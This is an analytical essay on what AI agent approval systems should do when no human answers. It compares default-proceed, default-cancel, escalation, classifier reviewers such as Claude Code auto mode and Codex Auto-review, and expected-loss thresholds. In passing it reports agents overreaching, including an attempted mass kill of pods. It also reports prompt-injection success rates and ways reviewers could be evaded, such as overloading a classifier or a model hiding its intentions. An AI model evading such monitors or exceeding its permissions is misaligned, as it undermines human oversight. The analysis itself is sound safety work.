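When an action expires, the system also has to deal with the steps that came before it. In the weekend sale, the agent should have requested approval for the price cut and the email together, before doing either. Where that isn't possible, the plan needs a way to undo the completed steps. Restoring the prices might require approval too, and that request could also expire because nobody reviews it. The owner can avoid this by agreeing in advance that the old prices return if the email expires without approval.

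Some steps can't be reversed, or are better left in place. If the agent has moved half the customer records to a new system, moving them back may be riskier than stopping there. The agent should then leave both systems readable and record where it stopped. Connic saves this kind of state for approved actions, so a resumed job doesn't repeat completed steps.

The notice to the owner should list what lapsed, what the agent had already done and any deadline that is now close. An insurance payment should appear above a newsletter. The notice should also include a resubmit button that has the agent prepare the action again and show the owner the new version, instead of replaying the old one.

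### What default-proceed also needs

Most of these requirements apply when silence lets an action run, though some take a different form.

| Requirement | Under default-proceed |
|---|---|
| Accurate message to the agent | The action ran, but nobody approved it |
| No repeats | A vetoed action must not return in another form |
| Late answers | A late veto becomes a request to reverse what is still reversible |
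| Exact content | The system runs only the version that the owner could have vetoed |
| Fresh check | The system checks current rules and facts just before it acts |
| Earlier steps | A veto partway through a job needs a safe stopping point |
| Notice to the owner | The owner learns what ran without an answer |

The fresh check matters most. Under default-cancel, somebody has approved every action that runs, perhaps minutes before, whereas under default-proceed an unreviewed action runs after the full waiting period without anyone having checked it against current circumstances.

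This also weakens the case for long windows. In the earlier table, extending the window from 12 to 24 hours stopped less than one more harmful action under default-proceed. That calculation assumed that harmless actions stay harmless. If just 1 percent of the 9,900 harmless actions became wrong during the extra 12 hours, the longer wait would create 99 bad actions while preventing less than one. A fresh check could stop many of them. If an action fails the check, it should lapse and its owner should receive the same notice as under default-cancel.

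The records must also not list an action as approved when nobody answered. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automated reviewer had allowed and found that the reviewer had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user had said or approved covered it. If a log lists the unanswered Friday email as "approved", a later reviewer may take that as permission for the next email.

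## What can a system do besides proceed or cancel?

If the marketing manager hasn't answered by 18:55, the system can ask a second person about the Friday email or let another model decide. It can carry out some actions immediately and undo them later if nobody confirms them. It can also let the agent act only while its user is watching. These alternatives leave fewer actions waiting for a reviewer who doesn't respond, but the system still needs a default.

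### Asking a second person

Escalation passes an unanswered request to someone else. At 18:55 the system might send the Friday email to the manager's deputy and allow another hour.

Suppose the deputy also checks the queue every four hours on average. Giving two such people an hour each has the same effect as giving one of them two hours. In the earlier example with 100 harmful actions, the chance that somebody looks rises from 22 to 39 percent, and default-proceed stops about 5 harmful actions instead of 3. Default-cancel drops about 6,000 harmless actions instead of 7,700, but stops only 66 harmful ones instead of 81, because the deputy approves most of the harmful actions they see.

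Even this small gain depends on the two people's absences being unrelated. If both leave the office at 17:30 on Friday, the deputy adds nothing. An on-call reviewer who answers 95 percent of escalated requests would help much more, raising total attendance to 96 percent. Under default-proceed, reviewers would then stop 13 harmful actions, close to the most they could stop given their poor detection.

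A backup may also make people less careful. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reviews experiments on social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the task. In two aviation studies, two-person teams noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In studies based on a chemical plant, people checked fewer of the automation's decisions when they had a partner, and in one study the pair together checked no more than one person alone did. If sharing the task cuts the manager's and the deputy's attendance from 22 to 12 percent each, escalation gains nothing.

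The people in those experiments worked side by side, whereas the deputy receives the emailed request only after the manager has failed to answer. The deputy therefore has less reason to assume that somebody else has checked it. But the manager has more reason to leave the checking to somebody else, knowing that the request will go to a deputy next.

Escalation also adds to the deputy's workload. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends limiting reviewers' load, with separate limits for each person, level of risk and period of time. It suggests watching for overload by tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour and the time spent on each request. A reviewer who approves 200 requests an hour can spend at most 18 seconds on each, on average.

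These measures don't show whether reviewers catch errors, so the same guidance recommends planting known errors in the queue and counting how many the reviewers stop. An organisation can also replay old requests, giving one group plenty of time to establish the right answers, and compare those answers with what reviewers catch under their normal load.

A planted request must be harmless if somebody approves it, and a handful of them gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent. Even so, a team that plants errors has some estimate of *d*, which most teams now have to guess.

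### Letting another model decide

An automated reviewer answers within seconds at any hour, so most actions never wait for a person. Claude Code's version is called auto mode and Codex's is called Auto-review.

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in auto mode first applies the user's own rules about what to allow, refuse or ask about. It then allows most read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder. A separate classifier model judges nearly everything else. By default, it blocks production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and many other risky actions, unless the user has clearly asked for them.

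The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, flags actions, and the model then reasons through the flagged ones. Anthropic found that the filter alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions. The second stage cut that to 0.4 percent but raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands. It deliberately withholds the agent's explanations, which might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the contents of web pages and files, which might contain injected instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

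Auto mode can also enforce a hold that exists only in the conversation. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployments until the user lifts the restriction. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space. If the shortened version omits the user's message, the hold is lost. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

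Codex's reviewer, a second Codex agent, has the narrower job of judging only requests that would otherwise need approval, chiefly those to act outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI, it receives a compact record of the session, including the results of relevant commands, and can look up missing facts without changing anything. It therefore has more context than Claude Code's classifier, but is also more exposed to text that an attacker may have written. AWS advises developers to use fixed rules to determine how risky a request is, because hostile text could lead a model to label a dangerous request as low-risk.

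Claude Code and Codex both stop automated review after repeated blocks. Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes if the user approves the action. Codex ends the agent's turn without asking about the action. If nobody is there, work stops in either case until somebody returns.

Some Claude Code sessions run from a script and can't ask anyone. In those sessions, the blocked action doesn't run, and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

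### How well automated review works

In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 that would have interrupted a user and denied the other 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, so interruptions fell from 720 to 3.

The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful. To estimate what the reviewer misses, Trębacz and colleagues tested it on artificial cases, because real traffic contains too few dangerous actions. It denied 90.3 percent of cases where the agent overstepped its instructions, for example by deleting data or weakening security, and 99.3 percent of prompt-injection cases involving untrusted code, stolen secrets or uploads to outsiders. When they added other attacks, such as destructive deletions, the prompt-injection rate fell to 90.2 percent,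 though they considered many of the extra misses too minor to block. These figures date from April 2026, and OpenAI has since released a newer version.

Anthropic's rates allow a rough comparison with default-cancel. In the one-hour example, a classifier that misses 17 percent of harmful actions and blocks 0.4 percent of ordinary ones would stop 83 harmful actions and drop about 40 harmless ones. Default-cancel would stop 81 harmful actions and drop about 7,700 harmless ones.

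The real gap is probably smaller. The 17 percent miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. The 0.4 percent false-alarm rate comes from everyday coding, but a company would hold its riskier actions, which are likely to trigger more false alarms. Still, false alarms would have to be nearly 200 times as common for the classifier to cancel as much harmless work as default-cancel does in this example.

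Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by having a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. The model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto-mode sessions.

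This comparison was not randomised: users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, quotes Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, who switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each command by hand. If many users do the same, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions even if auto mode prevents none.

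The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged auto-mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be equally common in both modes when all sessions are counted. Anthropic's result fits the experiment with 1,053 testers, in which auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. But we can't tell from Anthropic's result how much harm auto mode prevents in practice.

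A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs compared the two products' resistance to prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that difference seems to come from the models rather than the reviewers, because only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against the Claude models with no reviewer. The test is more informative about Auto-review's effect. Without it, 19.03 percent of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, so the reviewer stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

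Both companies warn against relying on these systems alone. Trębacz and colleagues write that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it offers no protection against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

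Anthropic has nonetheless extended auto mode beyond programming. On 22 October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Its published safety data come from Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence about an agent that handles email, where the classifier has to judge whether an offer is correct and whether these 4,000 customers should receive it.

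Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* tells users to stay close, or consider returning to manual approval, for work involving money, important files or messages sent in their name. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Under a rule like that, the Friday email would go back to the manager for approval, but the manager has gone home.

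### Acting first and undoing it later

Under provisional execution, the system carries out the action immediately and reverses it unless someone confirms it in time. Network engineers have long worked this way. For example, NETCONF, a standard protocol for configuring routers and other network equipment, has a feature called "confirmed commit" (Enns, 2011, *NETCONF Protocol*).

A confirmed commit is a settings change that a device undoes unless an engineer confirms it in time. The engineer sends the new settings, and the device applies them and starts a timer, ten minutes by default. If the engineer sends a second commit before the time runs out, the new settings stay. Otherwise the device restores the old ones. It also restores them if it restarts before the engineer confirms. The same happens if the connection closes before then, unless the engineer has chosen otherwise.

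Juniper Networks' *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* explains why it is useful to undo a change automatically unless someone confirms it. An engineer who makes a mistake on a distant router may lose the connection needed to repair it. The engineer then can't confirm the change either, so after ten minutes the router undoes it and restores access.

Silence is evidence of a problem here because the worst errors prevent anyone from confirming the change. The marketing manager's silence is unrelated to whether the Friday email is good. An agent that changes its owner's login settings is a much closer match, since a bad change could lock the owner out and leave them unable to confirm it.

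Provisional execution suits only actions that the system can fully reverse. Nobody can unsend the Friday email. Restoring the old prices on the website doesn't cancel the orders that customers placed during the price cut. If an agent opens a firewall for ten minutes, closing it again won't retrieve any data that an intruder copied.

A harmful action stays in effect for the whole waiting period, even if the system can reverse it afterward. A shorter wait limits the damage but gives people less time to confirm the good changes. If people reviewed only 22 percent of changes within an hour, the system would then reverse 78 percent of the harmless ones because nobody had looked at them. Customers would see prices fall and then rise again for no apparent reason.

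Reversal can also undo other people's work. Enns warns that restoring a shared configuration's old settings may remove changes somebody else has made since, and strongly suggests locking the configuration first. Suppose an agent cuts prices at 17:50 and a colleague corrects a product description at 18:10. If the system restores the whole catalogue at 18:50, it deletes the correction. A lock would prevent this, but it would keep the colleague from editing the catalogue for an hour.

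Coding is a better fit because software can track changes to files. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests several automated reviewers in a harness that rolls back any command the reviewer blocks and tells the agent why. It also includes YoloFS, which blocks nothing. YoloFS shows the agent a summary of each command's changes, offers commands for undoing them, and stages the result so the user can review one set of changes at the end instead of answering dozens of prompts. But rolling back files can't retrieve a password that a command has already sent to another computer.

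### Acting only while the user watches

A system can also avoid unattended actions by pausing the agent whenever its user becomes inactive. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* reports that ChatGPT agent, which could operate websites and apps for its user, had a "watch mode" that did this.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes watch mode as requiring supervision only on certain sites. Elsewhere, the agent sometimes continued after asking for feedback and getting none, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*.

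Watch mode amounts to an indefinite hold while the user is away and is close to default-proceed while the user is present. If the user is present but not paying attention, every action goes through except those that need a separate confirmation. Software can detect a moving mouse or an open window, but neither shows that the user is reading. Anthropic's testers were all at their screens when they approved most of the dangerous commands.

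Requiring a person to be present also gives up much of the benefit of having an agent. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, told Vorwerck about starting an agent in auto mode at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. Under watch mode, Zhou would have had to stay up while it worked.

OpenAI had withdrawn ChatGPT agent by September 2026, according to its help page, although the page still described watch mode further down. It directed users to ChatGPT Work, which can use a browser on a remote computer.

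OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* doesn't mention watch mode and advertises nearly the opposite, a task that can continue after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone. ChatGPT pauses when it needs information, a login or confirmation, and OpenAI designed it to ask before making a payment, confirming a booking or doing anything else that could be hard to reverse. So for this browser, OpenAI relies on the user to respond at important moments rather than watch throughout. If the user is asleep, the booking waits, and somebody else may take the appointment.

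### When the alternative gets no answer either

Each of these designs can end up where the Friday email started, with an action pending and nobody to settle it.

| Alternative | How it can run out of answers | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | The second reviewer is silent too | AWS advises a safe fallback, typically blocking the action |
| Claude Code's auto mode | The classifier returns no verdict | Claude Code denies the action |
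| Claude Code's auto mode | Repeated blocks, with no way to ask a user | The action doesn't run, and the agent continues other work |
| Confirmed commit | Nobody confirms in time | The device restores the old settings |
| Watch mode | The user becomes inactive | The agent pauses |

In every row, the system stops, postpones or undoes the action if it gets no response. A developer could instead let an action run whenever the classifier fails to respond, but an attacker could then get past the classifier by overloading it.

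The owner may not find out that the fallback applied. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the user gets a notification and can retry the action from a list of recent denials. When the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action without notifying the user or offering that way to retry.

With automated review, cancelling by default loses far fewer actions, because few need a person to review them. If users answered only 22 percent of requests in time, cancelling the rest would drop about 560 of the 720 actions in OpenAI's snapshot. With Auto-review, only three requests reach the user, and about two of them would be cancelled.

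The Friday email could easily be one of those two. Suppose the company requires a person to approve any message to customers. The manager doesn't answer by 18:55, and the deputy doesn't answer by 19:55. Nobody is watching the agent, and nobody can recall the email once it is sent. The system still has to send it, cancel it or leave it waiting until Monday.

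## Which stakes justify requiring an explicit release?

An action should require an explicit release when the expected harm of running it unreviewed is greater than the benefit lost by making it wait for approval. On plausible assumptions, a database deletion meets that test by a wide margin, an internal calendar invitation doesn't meet it, and the Friday email is a close call.

### The threshold for an unattended action

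Suppose the waiting period ends and nobody has looked at the action. Let *q* be the chance that the action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, and *B* the benefit if it isn't. Some of the benefit may survive a cancellation, because the owner may be able to resubmit the action later. Let *r* now be the share of *B* that survives; earlier it stood for the share of requests that people refuse.

If the action runs, the expected result is (1 − *q*)*B* − *qL*. If it lapses, the expected result is *r*(1 − *q*)*B*. Cancelling is therefore better when

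*L*/*B* > (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)/*q*

If one action in 100 is harmful and cancelling loses the whole benefit, cancelling is the better default only when the harm is more than 99 times the benefit. If 90 percent of the benefit survives cancellation, the threshold falls to 9.9 times. A newsletter that could go out almost as well on Monday should therefore be cancelled by default at a tenth of the stakes that would justify cancelling an offer that ends tonight.

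The formula assumes that harmful actions stay cancelled. If the owner resubmits every cancelled action and half of the harmful ones get through, cancelling prevents only half the harm, and the threshold doubles from 9.9 to 19.8.

*CATWAY* (2026) derives thresholds in a similar way for a robot that can execute a command, ask about it or refuse it. Under the paper's penalties, executing is better than asking only if the command is more than 18 times as likely to be clear as unsafe, with smaller multiples for other defects. If "clear" and "unsafe" were the only possibilities, the robot would ask once the chance of an unsafe command reached 1 in 19, or about 5 percent. For an unattended action, asking has already failed, so the only options are to run it or drop it.

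The formula doesn't include *a*, the share of held actions that people review, because both defaults lead to the same result when someone reviews the action. Raising *a* from 22 to 95 percent makes the choice of default matter less often, but doesn't change which default is better.

Attendance matters again if the default changes how often people look. The adjusted threshold is the original multiplied by the share of actions that expire under default-cancel and divided by the extra share of harmful actions that default-cancel stops. For example, reviewers might catch 60 percent of the harmful actions they see, and look at half the queue under default-proceed but 80 percent under default-cancel. Default-proceed would then stop 30 percent of harmful actions. Default-cancel would stop 68 percent, which is 38 points more, and 20 percent of all actions would expire. The threshold would fall from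 9.9 to about 5.2, so cancelling would be worthwhile at lower stakes.

Default-cancel can also stop fewer harmful actions than default-proceed. In the earlier comparison where reviewers rushed through the queue, it stopped 18 in 100, while default-proceed stopped 30. In that case, default-cancel isn't justified however large the loss a harmful action could cause, and the company should fix its reviewing first.

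### What raises the loss or the chance of harm

When an error is reversible, *L* is the damage done before someone reverses it plus the cost of the repair. A quick repair is less likely when an action is unattended, since the person who missed the request may also miss the result. If a wrong price goes live at 18:55 on Friday and costs a shop $100 an hour, fixing it within ten minutes limits the loss to about $17, but leaving it until 9:00 on Monday raises the loss to about $6,200. An action therefore counts as reversible here only if a person or an automatic check will notice the error in time.

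Irreversible mistakes early in a long job tend to do more harm because later steps build on them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes research on sequences of decisions in which such mistakes make a timely handover to someone else more valuable. Anthropic graded harm in real Claude Code sessions by how reversible it was and how far it reached. On its scale of 0 to 10, 0 was a reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

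Harm to third parties belongs in *L* even if none of it falls on the company. If the Friday email shows every recipient the other 3,999 addresses, the company may lose a few customers, but all 4,000 people lose some privacy. A company that counts only its own losses will let too many actions run. The customers can't veto the email because they don't know it is waiting.

The loss from an error is harder to estimate when the error can repeat across many actions. Suppose an agent prepares 500 refunds, each with a 1 percent chance of being wrong. The expected number of wrong refunds is five whether the errors are independent or all come from one misread rule, but in the second case there is a 1 percent chance that all 500 are wrong. That could cost more than 500 times as much as one bad refund, for example if it emptied the account that also pays wages. *L* should therefore be the loss from the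 whole batch, and a person should release the batch once instead of answering 500 prompts.

Anthropic reports that during a long session on its own systems, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A reviewer who saw only one of those deletions might have thought it routine. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources on how agents get permission to act, lists limits on the combined effect of many actions among the main unsolved problems.

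Hostile content in the agent's inputs raises *q*. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a way for outside text to gain the owner's authority. Suppose *q* is 0.1 percent for an agent that works only from the company's own records, and 2 percent for one that also reads outside email. If cancelling an action loses all of its value, the threshold is 999 for the first agent and 49 for the second.

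Attackers also choose the action, so *L* is likely to be larger than for an accident. In the prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned, a successful attack would have led to irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or stolen data, if it had been real.

A company can also reduce *L* instead of asking a person to approve each action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes nested limits on the damage one action can do, from a sandbox around the program to a cap on its budget. An agent that can refund at most $50 to a customer and $1,000 a day can't empty the account, so most of its refunds can run without approval.

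### Five worked actions

The examples below apply the formula to actions that nobody looked at. All the amounts are assumptions, and a company should replace them with its own.

- The calendar invitation is for an internal meeting. A wrong one wastes $20 of colleagues' time, and a correct one saves the same amount. Half the benefit survives, because someone can arrange the meeting later.
- The Friday email earns $2,000. A mistake in the discount costs $15 per customer, or $60,000. The company could repeat the sale the following weekend for half the benefit.
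- The supplier payment sends $20,000 to a bank account the company has never paid before. If the request is fraudulent, the company loses the whole sum. Paying on time is worth $1,000, and 95 percent of that survives a short delay.
- The database deletion saves $200 in storage costs. Deleting the wrong database costs $500,000, and waiting costs almost nothing.
- The code deployment reaches 5 percent of users at first, and automatic checks reverse it if errors rise. A bad version costs $500 before that happens. A good one is worth $1,000, of which 80 percent survives a delay.

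| Action | *q* | *L* | *B* | *r* | *L*/*B* | Threshold | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal calendar invitation | 5% | $20 | $20 | 0.5 | 1 | 9.5 | Proceed |
| Email to 4,000 customers | 2% | $60,000 | $2,000 | 0.5 | 30 | 24.5 | Cancel, narrowly |
| Supplier payment | 1% | $20,000 | $1,000 | 0.95 | 20 | 5.0 | Cancel |
| Database deletion | 1% | $500,000 | $200 | 0.99 | 2,500 | 1.0 | Cancel |
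| Reversible code deployment | 5% | $500 | $1,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.8 | Proceed |

Proceeding by default is better for the invitation and the deployment, although both go wrong more often in this example than the payment does. Cancelling 95 good invitations to stop five bad ones would cost more than it saved. The result for the deployment depends on being able to roll it back. If the new version also changed the database irreversibly, *L* might rise to $50,000. *L*/*B* would then be 50, and cancelling would be clearly better.

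The result for the deletion would hold even if only one deletion in 100,000 were harmful, because the threshold would then be about 1,000, still well below 2,500.

The result for the payment depends on its deadline. If a delay would destroy the whole benefit, *r* is zero, the threshold rises to 99, and the payment should run under the formula. For payments with real deadlines, the company would do better to use the purchase-order rule described earlier or phone someone before time runs out.

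Cancelling the email is only slightly better than sending it, with an expected gain of $220. If *q* were 1 percent instead of 2, the threshold would be 49.5 and sending it would be better. Few companies can estimate *q* that precisely. A team that has sent 300 similar emails without harm can say with 95 percent confidence only that *q* is below about 1 percent. To show with the same confidence that *q* is below 0.01 percent, the team would need about 30,000 harmless emails.

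### Losses that nobody can compensate

In an expected-value calculation, a 0.1 percent chance of losing $5 million counts the same as a certain loss of $5,000. A large company that takes many such risks can pay for the occasional loss out of its gains, but a small one may not survive long enough to do so.

Suppose a company has $1 million in the bank and uses an agent whose harmless actions earn $10,000 each. One action in 1,000 is harmful and costs $5 million, and cancelling an action loses its whole benefit. The ratio of loss to benefit, *L*/*B*, is 500, which is below the threshold of 999, so by the formula, every action should run. But the company needs 400 harmless actions in a row before it can cover one loss, and the chance that a harmful one comes first is about 33 percent.

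Money can't always repair harm to other people either. If an agent publishes patients' medical records, no payment makes them private again, and if it disables a safety alarm, somebody may die. In an expected-value calculation, a company's profits can also offset losses to people who receive none of the profit and never accepted the risk.

A stricter rule, from *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), also limits the chance of serious harm. An agent may proceed only if the action's expected loss is no greater than a set limit or the loss from not acting, and the chance of a loss above the set limit is low enough. If the highest acceptable chance were 1 in 10,000, every action in the small company's example would need an explicit release. That figure depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, so no formula can supply it.

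A team would need tens of thousands of harmless cases to show that it meets such a limit, so it is more practical to name the kinds of action whose worst outcome is unacceptable, such as deleting the only copy of a company's records. Those actions should need an explicit release however reliable the agent seems. So should any action whose *L*/*B* exceeds the threshold for every plausible value of *q*. If it exceeds the threshold for only some plausible values, as with the Friday email, harm to outsiders is a good reason to require a release. Other actions can proceed by default if someone will notice a mistake and can reverse it.

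For a few actions, approval at a prompt may be too weak a safeguard. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve some of these actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination. Users who want to take such an action have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### What current guidance covers

Governments and companies have published advice on which agent actions need human approval, but only some of it covers a request that nobody answers.

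The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has chosen to check. Its examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. It also recommends denying an action by default when the approval process fails, for instance because supervisors are unreachable. That would stop the Friday email if the system couldn't contact the manager. It is less clear whether a manager who received the request and ignored it would count as unreachable.

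AWS would let agents read data without approval, require one reviewer for low-risk changes, and apply stricter approval to financial transactions, data deletion and external communications. If no reviewer responds, it would use the escalation and fallback described earlier.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives similar advice as a formula. An agent should ask a person if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a budget. Any one of these conditions is enough, so a one-line email to a colleague would need approval because it can't be unsent.

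All three give the same result as the worked examples for the customer email and the deletion, and would normally require holding the payment too. They are stricter about the calendar invitation, which counts as a communication on IMDA's list and probably as a low-risk change on AWS's. If the usual AWS fallback then blocked the invitation, the company would miss a useful meeting to avoid a mistake that would cost $20.

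The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to override or reverse its output and stop it with a button or similar procedure. These powers resemble a veto, and the general rules don't cover what happens if nobody uses them. An agent that sends marketing email would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

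Article 14 does require explicit confirmation for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, so the action is blocked if either of them fails to answer. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate.

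These duties don't apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification. They start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one of those standards had appeared by October 2026.

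Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal paper, argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause that bias. The default for unanswered requests is one such design choice.

Anthropic advises personally reviewing high-stakes production changes but doesn't say what should happen if the reviewer never answers. The advice clearly applies to the database deletion. A deployment that reaches 5 percent of users and reverses itself probably isn't high-stakes in the same sense, so letting it proceed needn't conflict with the advice.

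| Guidance | What needs a person | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA | High-stakes, irreversible, unusual or user-chosen actions | Deny, if supervisors are unreachable |
| AWS | Low-risk changes, with stricter approval for payments, deletions and external messages | Escalate or use a safe fallback, typically blocking |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems in general | Someone must be able to override or stop the system | No rule |
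| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | Two people must confirm a match, with exceptions | No action |
| Anthropic | High-stakes production changes | No rule |

### Why few actions should need a yes

Requiring an explicit release is a safeguard only if the reviewer reads the request. A manager with 30 minutes a day for approvals can spend two minutes on each of 15 requests, but only 12 seconds on each of 150.

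Low-stakes requests can therefore make a company less safe. Suppose an agent prepares 20 high-stakes actions a week, each with a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 loss. Without review, the expected harm is $20,000 a week. The company then adds 500 calendar invitations to the same queue, with the figures from the table. If the reviewer's detection rate drops from 17 to 5 percent, as it did between early and late prompts among Anthropic's testers, expected harm rises by $2,400 a week. The wrong invitations would cost only $500 in total, so catching all of them would not offset the increase.

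Real reviewers' attention may fall by less than that, but in this example a drop of 2.5 percentage points is enough to offset the benefit of checking every invitation perfectly.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates how much to review by comparing the expected harm of an unreviewed action with the cost of reviewing it. The harm per action grows as more actions run unreviewed, because errors spread from one to the next. In an example where the harm is a third of the review cost, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. If the harm is at least as large as the review cost, the formula gives a review share of 100%. But the formula doesn't account for reviewers becoming less careful as requests pile up, so the best share is probably lower.

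Because attention is limited, a company also can't judge each request entirely in isolation. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled several agents that need information from one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. They proved that no policy based only on each task's own state is optimal, because answering one agent keeps the others waiting. In 864 simulated cases, a method that accounts for these delays cut costs by an average of 18 to 31 percent compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

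The model concerns clarifying questions and assumes every answer is correct, so it leaves out careless approval. But permission prompts compete for attention in the same way. The threshold formula leaves out the reviewer's time, so an action that barely exceeds the threshold may not be worth adding to a crowded queue.

Wang and colleagues mention that when staffing is tight, OpenTable, the restaurant-booking company, can adjust the rules for when its customer-service agents escalate to a person. This makes sense for minor questions, but doing the same for irreversible actions would let more of them run when fewer people were around to notice the damage.

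There are safer ways to shorten the queue. AWS describes standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and later matching actions run without asking. It advises limiting each one to a specific command or resource, and either excluding high-risk actions or having someone reconfirm them regularly. According to IMDA, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy reads files without asking, and an approval to edit files lasts for one session. CodeBuddy can also ask again about an approved command if a new version looks suspicious, such as a command for fetching documentation that now also writes a file.

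With fewer requests, a company can make each approval more demanding. IMDA suggests that reviewers of high-risk actions give a written reason before they approve or reject. For a payment, the reviewer might have to copy the last four digits of the account number from the supplier's original invoice. That would be hard to do by reflex, and reviewers would not tolerate doing it 150 times a day.
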